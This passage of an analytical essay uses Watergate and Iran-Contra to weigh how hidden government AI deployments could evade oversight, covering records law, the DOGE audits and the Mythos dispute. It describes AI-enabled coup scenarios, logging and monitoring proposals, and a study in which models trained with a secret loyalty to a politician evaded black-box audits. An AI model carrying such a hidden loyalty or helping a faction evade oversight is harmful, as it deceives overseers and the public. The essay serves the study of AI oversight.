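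| Agencies mostly investigated themselves | Inspectors general in a dozen agencies, from 1978 | The law gave none to the CIA or the NSC staff |
| A president could have his own investigator fired | Independent counsels, from 1978 | Walsh was able to start only after the operations were public |

Congress passed the 1978 independent counsel law in response to the firing of Archibald Cox, the Watergate special prosecutor, in October 1973. Cox was demanding the White House tapes, and Nixon ordered the attorney general to fire him. The attorney general and his deputy both left office rather than do it, so the Justice Department's third-ranking official dismissed Cox. Under the 1978 law, a panel of three judges chose the independent counsel at the attorney general's request. Only the attorney general could remove the counsel, and only for good cause.

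Most of the reforms depended on someone inside the executive branch first drafting a finding, giving a committee a truthful answer or putting a memo in the right file. For the contra operation, that responsibility fell to North, McFarlane and Poindexter, who were running it. The CIA had its own inspector general, but he worked for Casey, who supported what North was doing.

The laws still made a difference. CIA lawyers insisted on a finding after the November 1985 flight because the law required one, though Poindexter later tore it up. Walsh also investigated two administrations for more than six years, and neither president fired him.

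### The rules of 1989 and 1991

In 1989 Congress gave the CIA an inspector general whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. The CIA director can stop an inspector general's inquiry to protect vital national security interests, but must explain the decision to the intelligence committees within seven days. Under this rule, Casey could have blocked an inquiry into Ilopango, but he would have had to tell Congress about it.

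A 1991 law then rewrote the rules for covert action, with particular episodes of Iran-Contra in mind.

| Rule since 1991 | What it would have changed | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A finding must be in writing, or within 48 hours in an emergency | Reagan approved Israel's 1985 shipments only orally | The president can still keep the finding from most of the government |
| A finding cannot approve something that has already happened | Reagan's finding of December 1985 did exactly that | Participants can still claim they had informal approval |
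| It must name every government body with a significant part | No finding named the NSC staff for the contra operation | Officials can skip the finding altogether |
| It must say whether outsiders will take part | Secord's companies handled the missiles and the money | It need not identify them |
| Congress must get notice beforehand, or "in a timely fashion" with reasons | Congress heard nothing for ten months after the January 1986 finding | The law still sets no number of days |

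Bush had refused to sign an earlier version in 1990. He objected to wording under which a request to a foreign government or private citizen could have counted as a covert action. Congress removed that wording, which would have covered McFarlane's appeal to the Saudi ambassador. Bush also said that if he ever delayed notice, he expected to tell Congress within a few days, but he reserved a constitutional right to wait longer.

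The ban on retroactive findings is probably the most useful change, because a lawyer can no longer offer one to officials who have already acted. The law covers only attempts to influence conditions abroad, so a burglary like the one at Fielding's office would still be governed by the Fourth Amendment and ordinary criminal law, as it was in 1971.

### Prosecuting a president or an aide now

Congress let the independent counsel law expire in June 1999, although the Supreme Court had upheld it as constitutional in 1988. Many Republicans had turned against the law during Walsh's investigation, and many Democrats during Kenneth Starr's investigation of President Bill Clinton.

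Special counsels have replaced independent counsels. The attorney general appoints them under Justice Department regulations, can remove them for cause, and can rewrite the regulations. One special counsel prosecuted Donald Trump for keeping classified documents at his Florida resort. According to NPR's *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (2026), a federal judge threw out the case over how the prosecutor had been appointed, and the Justice Department dropped it after Trump won re-election.

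A president now has much more protection from prosecution than Nixon could have counted on. In July 2024, the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Trump v. United States* that former presidents have absolute immunity for using their core constitutional powers. For other official acts they have at least presumptive immunity, which prosecutors can overcome only by showing that a charge would pose no danger of intruding on the executive branch. They have no immunity for unofficial acts. Courts may not consider a president's motives when deciding whether an act was official, and prosecutors may not use immune acts as evidence of another crime.

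The "smoking gun" tape, on which Nixon agreed to use the CIA to hold back the FBI, shows how much the immunity ruling could matter. A president directs both agencies, so a court today would probably start by presuming Nixon immune, and it would not consider his wish to protect his campaign when deciding whether the order was official. The majority reasoned that presidents who feared prosecution might avoid bold decisions, and that each administration might start prosecuting the one before. Those are real risks, but the ruling also covers some of the conduct that ended Nixon's presidency.

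Presidential immunity would have changed less in Iran-Contra, because Walsh never charged Reagan and the immunity does not cover aides. Someone in North's position could still face trial. The president could pardon him, though, and would have absolute immunity for doing so because pardoning is a core presidential power.

### The inspectors general Trump removed

On 24 January 2025, four days into his second term, Trump fired about 17 inspectors general by email, citing "changing priorities". A 2022 law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed, case-specific reasons before removing an inspector general. Eight of those fired sued. The administration argued that the Constitution lets a president remove such officials at will and that Congress could not impose these conditions.

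Judge Ana Reyes ruled in September 2025 that the firings had broken the law, but she did not reinstate anyone. Trump could have given notice and fired them again a month later. The notice rule can therefore delay a removal and force a president to explain it, but it can't keep an inspector general in office. It also relies on Congress to use the 30 days to object.

The inspectors general of the Education Department, the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and the Small Business Administration (SBA) were among the eight who sued. Another auditor, which Trump could not fire by email as he had the inspectors general, soon began scrutinizing all three agencies.

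### The GAO's audit of DOGE

Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) by executive order on his first day back in office, to modernise federal technology and cut costs. Under the order, agency heads had to give it full and prompt access to all unclassified records and computer systems. DOGE was announced publicly and had a legal basis in the order. But, as with a hidden operation, its access raised the question of whether Congress could find out what a small White House-led team had done inside the agencies.

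The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, spent 18 months on that question at six agencies. GAO's *DOGE* (2026), published on 29 September, says that four agencies reported giving DOGE teams access to more than 23 systems, some of which held personal information. The auditors could not determine whether team members could view or change that information. The Department of Veterans Affairs and the Small Business Administration did not answer the questions about access.

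The audit also asked whether the teams had followed security rules. Its results, as the GAO summarised them, were patchy:

| Agency | What it showed the auditors | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) | Six team members had a privacy briefing and four finished security training | Proof of training for the rest |
| Education Department | Five of six members signed the rules for using its systems | The sixth signature |
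| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | One background check in progress and one from 2017 | Whether the 2017 check had a favourable result |
| National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), SBA and VA | Nothing on controls | Everything the auditors had asked for |

None of this proves that DOGE misused any data. The GAO found no evidence that the DOGE team at the National Labor Relations Board got into the personnel systems it had asked to use. But the auditors obtained more information at the Treasury, and in April 2026 they reported that a DOGE team there had broad access to three payment systems and that one member had failed to secure information properly. By September, the Treasury bureau concerned had carried out none of the GAO's six recommendations.

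The agencies gave several reasons for withholding information from the GAO. Bracken (2026), in *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices*, reports that NOAA's general counsel said the GAO could not conduct an audit at the request of a committee's ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. The CFPB, the SEC and the Education Department cited pending lawsuits or the nature of the information. The CFPB also complained of an "undue burden" and said the auditors did not understand how the government manages its executives. The GAO replied that it had a legal right to the information, routinely got similar material from these agencies and kept it confidential.

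NOAA's objection is weak because the statute lets the head of the GAO begin an evaluation on his or her own initiative, even though it mentions requests from committees rather than from individual members. Concern about lawsuits is more understandable, since anything an agency tells an auditor might help the people suing it. That concern could justify negotiating over particular documents, but it hardly explains why the VA and the SBA did not reply.

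The problem went beyond these six agencies. In an earlier review of DOGE staff, the Executive Office of the President did not respond to the GAO's requests for training records and financial disclosures. Other agencies supplied information on 64 people who also held White House posts. Only 18 of them were shown to have completed records management training, although some of the others may have done it elsewhere. The Washington Post saw emails in which a lawyer for the health department told the auditors that the department's position had not changed and that it would like to "close out the engagement".

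The GAO can sue for records, a power Congress confirmed in 2017. But its best-known attempt, a 2002 suit over Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, failed when a judge ruled that the GAO had no standing. Officials also take less legal risk by not replying than by sending false letters, as McFarlane did in 1985, because prosecutors can't charge them with lying if they made no statement.

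### The dispute over presidential records

After resigning, Nixon made an agreement that would have let him order the destruction of his own records. Congress overrode it with a 1974 law covering his papers and tapes, and in 1978 the Presidential Records Act made the official records of later presidents public property. The act is especially important for the NSC staff because a court ruled in 1996 that the NSC is not an agency, so the separate law on agency records does not protect its papers.

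On 1 April 2026 the Justice Department declared the whole Presidential Records Act unconstitutional. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of the Presidential Records Act* (2026) argues that Congress has no power to preserve a president's papers merely for posterity, just as it could not seize the papers of Supreme Court justices. The opinion relies heavily on the history that presidents from George Washington onwards decided which papers to show Congress and, until Nixon, took their files with them when they left. It also cites *Trump v. United States* on the independence of the presidency, extending a ruling about criminal charges to a dispute about records.

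The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Authority to Regulate Presidential Recordkeeping* notes that the executive branch customarily treats such opinions as binding. The White House counsel's office issued new guidance the next day. American Oversight's *Watchdogs, Historians Urge Appeals Court to Uphold Order Blocking Trump's Evasion* (2026) says the guidance made preservation voluntary and told staff not to keep text messages except in narrow circumstances. American Oversight is one of the groups suing the administration, so this is an opponent's description.

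The White House says it will keep its records anyway. *Trump White House to Preserve Records Despite DOJ Opinion* (Lucas, 2026) reported in April 2026 that a spokeswoman, Abigail Jackson, had promised "a rigorous records retention program". In court, the administration has argued that the act is burdensome and could discourage advisers from speaking frankly to the president.

On 20 May Judge John Bates found that the groups challenging the opinion were likely to win, and ordered White House staff, including the NSC, to keep following the act. The administration appealed, and three judges of the D.C. Circuit heard the case on 16 October. Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim* reports that the judges pressed the administration's lawyer to say where a president's authority over his work documents would end.

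The historical argument has some force, since nobody disputes that earlier presidents treated their papers as private property. But the Supreme Court upheld the 1974 law on Nixon's records in 1977, and every president from Reagan to Biden complied with the 1978 act. Just Security's *The Presidential Records Act is Constitutional* says that hardly any scholars had questioned the act. Michael Edney, a conservative lawyer who worked for George W. Bush's NSC, told NPR that Congress could probably require presidents to preserve records, but that the act's provisions giving Congress access and presuming public release are constitutionally doubtful.

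Edney's distinction matters for detecting off-the-books operations. Investigators in 1986 could fight for access to North's memos and messages only if those records still existed. If preservation becomes voluntary, an official who shreds a memo may not be breaking any records law, although shredding it to obstruct an investigation would still be a crime.

### Are the president's chatbot exchanges records?

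In October 2026 Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the top Democrats on the House judiciary and oversight committees, applied the same act to AI in response to a Time report about an Oval Office meeting in December 2025. Trump had reportedly spent hours there questioning Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, with Musk present. One question was how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro, and Grok answered that many would probably celebrate. American forces captured Maduro a few weeks after the meeting.

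The congressmen called this "deeply troubling" because Trump had consulted a chatbot but not Congress. The sequence of events does not show that Grok's answer influenced him, and AFP's *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) notes that there is no evidence the chatbot determined the operation. The military had other sources of advice, and any president might have asked an aide the same question.

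The letter from the House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026) quotes the act's definition of presidential records as documentary materials that the president or his staff "created or received" in the course of official duties. On this reading, a president creates a prompt and receives the answer, so both belong to the United States whether or not the answer changed his mind. The letter names ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity as well as Grok, and covers advisers throughout the Executive Office of the President.

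Raskin and Garcia asked for a closed-door briefing by 11 November. They wanted it to cover retention policies, contracts with AI companies, security safeguards and how the White House would detect violations, according to *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (Wilkinson, 2026). A White House official told Politico that the White House "preserves all required records in accordance with the law", as The Daily Beast reported in *Trump Hit With Demand Over His Secret Chatbot Sessions*. The reply does not specify which records the White House considers required. The Justice Department's opinion implies that the act requires none, but under Bates's order the act still applies.

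The congressmen's reading seems right for an aide who asks a chatbot a policy question on a government computer. It is harder to apply to a conversation like the one in the Oval Office. If Trump spoke to Grok on Musk's phone, the only written version might be in Musk's account or on his company's servers, and Musk no longer worked for the government. The act requires officials who use private accounts to copy their messages to an official account within 20 days, but it defines electronic messages as communication "between individuals". A chatbot is arguably not an individual, so officials could claim that this rule doesn't apply.

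Federal agencies come under a different records law. According to Wilkinson, the National Archives has interpreted it to mean that agencies should keep AI prompts and results they rely on for decisions or official business, but need not keep those used only for personal convenience. Each agency decides which exchanges fall into which category, so an official who wants an exchange to disappear may be the first to judge whether it was important enough to keep.

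## What the precedents imply for a hidden AI deployment

North needed pilots, arms dealers, a lawyer in Geneva and a secretary to retype and shred his files. An official setting up a hidden AI deployment could get the desk work done with far fewer people, but would still need a model, computers to run it, data and somebody to administer it. Most of these would come from organisations that keep their own records.

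Nobody has yet exposed an AI operation on the scale of the contra network. The closest reported case is much smaller. Revolving Door Project's *Tracking Uses of AI in the Trump Administration* (2026) cites a May 2025 press report that Musk's DOGE team had run a customised version of Grok on Homeland Security data without the department's approval. The list is kept by an advocacy group hostile to the administration. If the press report is right, this was a hidden AI deployment, although DOGE was a public body with the president's backing.

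### Authority

AI changes legal authority the least. Only the president can sign a covert-action finding, even if a model drafts it. An aide who had no power to order a search in 1971 would still have none if software did the searching.

AI might make it harder to notice that a covert operation lacks the president's signature. In November 1985 the CIA's lawyers knew they had a problem as soon as they heard that an agency airline had carried missiles to Tehran. In the Miller Center's *Losing public law values*, an excerpt from a 2025 book, the law professor Ashley Deeks argues that a lawyer can question a policymaker more easily than find out which factors an algorithm used. She expects power over secret operations to shift from lawyers to engineers as a result. Nobody has settled who is responsible for an AI system's errors, so an official who wanted deniability could blame the system for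 a result he or she had requested.

Definitions are also likely to cause trouble, as they did when lawyers argued over whether the Boland Amendment covered the NSC staff. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) examines more than 20 enacted and proposed laws in the United States and the European Union for whether they would apply to an AI system that only its developer uses. In most of them, "deploy" could mean more than a public or commercial release, but a lawyer could argue that it doesn't. The paper recommends that companies write rules on who may use their most capable internal systems, set up an oversight board, and share information about those systems with selected government agencies. Sharing information would do little good if the agency's contact belonged to the faction, as the CIA officer at Ilopango discovered when he reported to Fiers.

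### People, and the argument about coups

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, notes that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who may refuse orders. AI systems that obeyed a single leader could replace these people. The head of an AI company who had replaced its staff with such systems could use each generation to build a secret loyalty into the next, without any other human knowing. A few executives or officials might also keep the most capable systems to themselves and set millions of copies to work on strategy, weapons or hacking.

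The coup report assumes AI that beats the best human experts in those fields, a level it described in April 2025 as far beyond the systems of the time. A hidden AI deployment needs much less capable AI. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) think many of the risks they describe in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* could arise from systems that already exist or are in development. They point out that a civil servant who refuses an illegal order has legal protection, and one who obeys may face prosecution under the next president. These incentives to refuse don't apply to an AI system. By default it also won't leak, because its engineers will have built it to protect government secrets, so officials may turn to it for their most controversial work.

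The older cases suggest that a small faction would gain less from replacing people with AI than the theory implies. Hunt went to men who had known him since the Bay of Pigs, and Secord hired people he had worked with for years. Groups chosen that way already contain few people who would refuse. The refusals that stopped something came from people the planners had not chosen, such as Hoover in 1970 and the CIA officials who would not buy the Enterprise's planes. Replacing the burglars with software would not have overcome Hoover's refusal, though replacing much of the FBI might have. Forethought's later article, *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, also takes its example of a valuable refusal from an official organisation. It credits South Korean commanders who refused orders in the 2024 constitutional crisis with probably preventing a greater catastrophe.

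The CIA's psychiatrists resisted writing a profile of Ellsberg, and the job took them more than three months. A language model could write something similar from press articles and FBI documents in minutes, unless its developer had trained it to decline.

Replacing staff with AI would probably remove more potential witnesses than people who would refuse to take part. Fawn Hall told investigators about the shredding and the notebooks, and Roland Farina helped them rebuild the Enterprise's accounts. Software could have done the typing and bookkeeping, but it could not have replaced Charles Allen, who inferred the diversion from outside the operation, or the Sandinista soldiers who shot down the plane. The exposure arithmetic suggested that a smaller team does not reduce such risks.

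AI agents also don't take a share of the profits. Secord, Hakim and Clines took about $4.6 million in profit on the contras' weapons, which left accounts for investigators to follow.

### Money, computing power and suppliers

A modest AI deployment might need no secret fund. Agencies already pay for software and AI services, so a faction could use officially funded systems for unofficial work, just as the Plumbers drew official salaries for theirs. A financial audit would then find nothing wrong. To train a new frontier model, however, a faction would need to partner with one of the few organisations that can afford it.

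The supplier matters more than the money, because a company that runs a model on its own computers can cut off a customer and may be able to see what the customer is doing. But Forethought notes that government contracts often require the company to retain no data, in which case it can't later show investigators what an official asked.

Developers have even less control over models that anyone can download. According to the Revolving Door Project, WIRED saw materials showing that DOGE affiliates at the Office of Personnel Management had used one such model, Meta's Llama 2, to sort federal workers' replies to a mass email inviting them to resign. In such a case, the people who could notice and object are the agency's technical staff, because someone has to provide the machines and grant access to the emails.

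### Logs and who can read them

An AI system may be easier to audit than a human staff. Forethought's policy article argues that AI systems reason in writing and create records as they work, and that other AI systems could scan this material for suspicious behaviour. Investigators learned what North had been doing largely because he wrote so much down, whereas a properly logged AI system would record every instruction even if its user was discreet.

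The log helps only if it survives and somebody outside the operation can read it. North altered memos he had taken from an official file, but the messages he deleted survived on backup tapes that other people kept. A log that the user's own office controls would be vulnerable to the same kind of tampering as the file.

An agency can also preserve a complete log and still withhold it. WIRED reported in July 2026 that the housing department had withheld more than 100 documents about DOGE's use of AI to select rules and contracts to cancel. Its reasons included "draft of AI prompt" and "deliberative AI input". Revolving Door Project, which lists the story in its tracker, calls these privileges nonexistent. That may be slightly unfair to the second, because the law protects some discussion before a decision, but it is unclear from the label why a prompt given to an AI should count as deliberation.

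Forethought proposes that the government log all its use of AI and that the law treat the logs as federal records. Systems would automatically flag suspicious behaviour to an outside body, such as a congressional committee or a court like the one that supervises foreign intelligence surveillance. National security whistleblowers could talk to Congress more freely, and the GAO would get more capacity to audit AI used in secret work. Forethought suggests adding such rules to the defence and intelligence bills that Congress has to pass every year, and concedes that some of the rules may slow the government's adoption of AI.

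The outside flag is the most promising of these proposals. Allen's suspicions went to senior CIA officials and to Poindexter, who had approved the diversion. A report sent straight to a committee would have been much harder to suppress. Treating logs as federal records would leave a gap at the White House and NSC, where, judging by the history, records matter most. Their papers come under the Presidential Records Act, which the Justice Department now calls unconstitutional. More auditors would help only where agencies answer them, and several agencies did not answer the GAO about DOGE.

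The people running a hidden deployment would by definition ignore a rule requiring them to log it. But the deployment would probably have to use official databases and accounts, which can keep their own logs.

### AI that refuses to break the law

Investigators read logs after the event, but another proposal is to build AI systems that refuse illegal orders in the first place. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues use "AI henchmen" to mean agents that are loyal to their users and have no built-in duty to obey the law. They want the law to place duties directly on AI agents, at least in high-stakes work such as government, and to require developers to design agents that meet those duties. Agents would stay loyal to their users within those limits.

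In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) suggest that Congress fund government AI agents only after the executive has shown, by a set test, that the agents follow the law. Their reason is that punishment is a weak safeguard when the government uses AI agents. They take up the hypothetical from the dissent in *Trump v. United States*, in which a president orders a Navy SEAL team to assassinate a rival. The president might be immune, but the SEALs would have a legal duty to refuse and could go to prison if they obeyed. Nobody can imprison an AI agent, and legal immunities often protect the officials and agencies that use one.

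The Fielding burglary is an easy case for judging how much such a system would have hindered the earlier operations. The search had no warrant, and nobody with any claim to authorise it had done so. An agent could have found this out by asking, but it would have needed some way to check the answer, since Barker and Martinez took Hunt's word.

The contra network is a harder case. An agent asked to schedule weapons flights in late 1985 would have found two conflicting official opinions on whether the Boland Amendment covered the NSC staff. An agent asked to discard White House messages in April 2026 would have found the Justice Department's opinion that the records law was void, and would have had to decide whether to obey the statute or the president's lawyers. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan list this among their open questions. They believe there are good arguments that Congress can impose the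 requirement without intruding on the president's authority to interpret the law for the executive branch. But they want the constitutional case to be airtight because the Supreme Court is sympathetic to executive power.

North's operation exposes a weakness in tying the rule to appropriations. Conditions on public money don't bind people who get their money elsewhere, or who never submit their system for testing. The safeguard would be stronger if developers built it into every copy of a model they supplied. O'Keefe and colleagues report that leading AI companies already instruct their agents to follow the law, so an ordinary commercial model might refuse to help a faction. A version without those limits wouldn't refuse, so Forethought's coup report recommends that companies guard such versions even against their own senior executives.

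### Testing a model for secret loyalties

Refusals also offer little protection if someone has trained the model to make exceptions. A secret loyalty is a model's tendency to covertly advance one person's interests while otherwise behaving normally. This danger differs from a hidden AI deployment because the agency may know about the system and have approved it without knowing about the loyalty. A faction could then work through official AI without setting up its own.

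Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested whether auditors could find a secret loyalty in a model. They trained three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an openly available Chinese model, to favour a particular politician by encouraging users to act on extreme views when doing so would help that politician. The models did this in about 70 percent of new test conversations where the user showed such views. They almost never did it for a different politician (at most once in 100 conversations) or when the user lacked such views (at most once in 40).

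The auditors could talk to the models but not look inside them. They asked direct questions and tried four other ways to get the models to reveal the loyalty, with 30 replies for each method and model. The researchers varied how much the auditors knew at the start.

| What the auditor knew | Detection by direct questions | Detection by the other methods |
|---|---|---|
| That models can have hidden objectives | 0 percent | 0 percent |
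| That models can have secret loyalties | 0 percent | 0 percent |
| The kind of conversation that triggers the loyalty | 0 percent | 0 percent |
| Which politician the model favours | 10 to 17 percent | 0 to 13 percent |

An automated auditor called Petri, which ran 20 longer investigations for each model and level of information, did no better without the politician's name. Even with both the name and the trigger, its results were unclear. Human reviewers saw the loyal behaviour in 40 to 50 percent of the investigations of the trained models, but they also saw something resembling it in 70 percent of the investigations of the smallest model before any training.

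Checking the training data worked better. The researchers mixed the harmful examples into ordinary conversations, drew 100 random transcripts from each mixture, and had another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate how concerning each one was. When one example in eight was harmful, seven transcripts got the top rating, and five of those were harmful. When one in 32 was harmful, three got the top rating, and one of those was harmful. The samples would have contained about 12 and three harmful examples respectively, so Haiku seems to have given most of them a lower rating. It still found at least one in each sample, and Lamerton and Roger argue that one is enough to start an investigation.

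The samples were small, the models were fairly small, and the loyalty was narrow and did not always appear when it should have. Lamerton and Roger expect that auditors who can examine a model's internal workings might do better, and warn that more sophisticated attackers might get past a data check. Still, the pattern resembles Iran-Contra, where members of Congress learned almost nothing from questioning McFarlane in 1985 and North in 1986, while investigators later learned a great deal from bank records and back-up tapes. An agency that buys a model should probably insist that independent auditors see the training data as well as the finished product.

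### The Social Security data copy

Any AI system meant to investigate or watch people needs data about them. In 2025 Chuck Borges, the chief data officer of the Social Security Administration, filed a whistleblower complaint alleging that DOGE had made a live copy of the agency's central database in a cloud system with little or no independent oversight. The database holds the names, birth dates, citizenship status and Social Security numbers of hundreds of millions of people. Borges later resigned and felt he had been forced to.

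The administration first denied the problems, then partly corrected itself in a court filing in January 2026. The Substack account Eyes On Ice summarises the filing in a fiercely partisan post, so its loaded language should be discounted. According to the post, the government acknowledged that DOGE staff had used unapproved outside servers, and that the agency could not tell what data had gone to them or whether it still existed. One DOGE employee had also signed a "Voter Data Agreement" with a political group that wanted to find voter fraud and overturn election results in some states. The agency's leaders had not known about the agreement and, according to the filing, had seen no evidence that any data reached the group.

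The filing supports Borges's general worry about weak controls, but the post seems to go too far in treating it as proof that he was right. The outside servers and the cloud copy seem to be separate matters, so admitting to one doesn't establish the other. Neither account shows anyone using the data for AI.

The episode is still useful as a partial analogy. Somebody in charge of data noticed a copy outside the normal controls and reported it, and a hidden AI deployment would risk the same kind of exposure. But copying data leaves the original in place, so nobody misses it, and a year later outsiders still could not establish what had happened. In November 2026 the watchdog group American Oversight sued the agency for records. One question, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog sues to learn if DOGE employee stole database* (2026), was whether a DOGE employee had taken the whole database.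 The GAO audit published that September covered six other agencies but not Social Security.

Hager (2025) reported in *The Untold Saga of What Happened When DOGE Stormed Social Security* that key members of the DOGE team had by then moved into permanent jobs at the Social Security Administration, including its top technology posts. North hoped to move part of his operation into a regular agency when he tried to sell his planes to the CIA, but the CIA turned him down.

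### Anthropic's Mythos and the presidential ban

In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon were in a contract dispute over its Claude model, which the Pentagon wanted to use for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on excluding mass domestic surveillance and the development of autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump ordered all agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Taft's *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, notes that existing users had six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also declared the company a "supply-chain risk", a label that no other American company had received as of September, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

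On 7 April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it considered so good at hacking that it let only about 40 organisations use it. A week later Politico reported that federal agencies were quietly sidestepping Trump's ban on Anthropic, and that a Commerce Department centre was testing the model's hacking skills. *Federal agencies skirt Trump's Anthropic ban to test its advanced AI model* (Rajan, 2026) relayed the story for Reuters, which could not immediately confirm it. On 19 April Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, citing two sources, that the National Security Agency was using Mythos. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which was then telling a court that Anthropic's tools threatened national security. The Pentagon declined to comment and the NSA did not respond.

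The ban that agencies were supposedly evading in mid-April was probably not in force, so this does not look like a hidden AI deployment. Defense One's *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic ban, calling it illegal retaliation* (2026) reported that Judge Rita Lin blocked enforcement of both the president's order and the Pentagon's label on 26 March. Lin (2026) delayed the effect of her ruling by seven days, to 2 April, and left the Pentagon free to drop Anthropic by lawful means.

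The use of Mythos wasn't much of a secret inside the government either. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) described talks between the White House and the company, and staff of at least three congressional committees had held or asked for briefings. *White House moves to deploy Mythos amid legal feud with Anthropic* reported a memo in which the federal chief information officer told Cabinet departments that the administration was preparing safeguards so that agencies could use a modified version. By the end of April the White House was drafting guidance to get agencies around the supply-chain label, according to a second Axios *Scoop* (2026). Contradictory instructions explain all this better than a parallel apparatus does. In June the intelligence agencies were already using the model, while technology chiefs elsewhere complained in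 Defense One's *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (2026) of a "general prohibition" on dealing with Anthropic and near-silence from the White House.

Events that June showed how much users depend on a supplier. On June 12, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals, including those working for American companies, from two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic then disabled both models for every customer (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). Parts of the NSA also lost Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). The Commerce Department lifted its restrictions less than three weeks after imposing them, in what Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026)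 called recurring flip-flopping. Anyone secretly using those models through Anthropic's service would have lost them too.

The contract dispute also shows what a supplier risks by refusing. Weinberger could have withheld the Army's missiles in 1986 but did not. When Anthropic held to its conditions, the government tried to bar it from federal business and from dealings with military contractors. A court intervened, but a smaller company might have given in before then.

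### Scandals, coups and open orders

Neither the Plumbers nor North tried to seize power. Nixon's men came closest when they bugged the opposing party in an election year, but Nixon resigned when he lost his support in Congress. These cases can't show how a coup would go, with or without AI. Forethought is concerned with the moment when a leader no longer needs anyone's consent. In the closest American precedents, the aides involved still feared prosecutors and newspapers.

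The precedents are better evidence about lesser abuses. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan imagine tax-office AI that selects the president's opponents for audits and leaves no record of the decision. Nixon wanted the IRS to audit his opponents too. Doing this with AI would require no army or superhuman intelligence, and it might go on for years before anyone compared the people audited with a list of the president's opponents.

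A more serious objection is that a president may have no reason to hide an AI deployment. The Plumbers and North's network existed because the official agencies would not or could not do the work. If AI agents did most of an agency's work and followed the president's instructions, there might be nobody inside to refuse, and the president would not need a secret unit. O'Keefe and colleagues describe a president who commands a "swarm of loyal robotic bureaucrats" in place of a sprawling staff with values of their own. They don't oppose government use of AI, and they grant that an elected president has a fair claim to see policies carried out. In one scenario in Forethought's coup report, a popular president announces the change openly, officials resign in protest, and the courts allow it.

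This danger seems more likely than a secret AI system. In June 2026 Trump publicly signed a memorandum to speed up the use of advanced AI in the military and intelligence agencies. The large advantage of open orders over the older cases is that Congress can cut off the money and opponents can sue before the work is finished. North's critics had no such chance, because he and McFarlane denied that there was an operation to stop.

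Once an agency uses AI openly for thousands of tasks, an insider could give an approved system an unapproved job without buying or building anything. According to the Revolving Door Project, Brookings counted more than 3,600 uses of AI in federal inventories for 2025, up 69 percent in a year. Congress can learn from these inventories which systems an agency has, but it would need the logs to find out what a particular official asked one of them to do.
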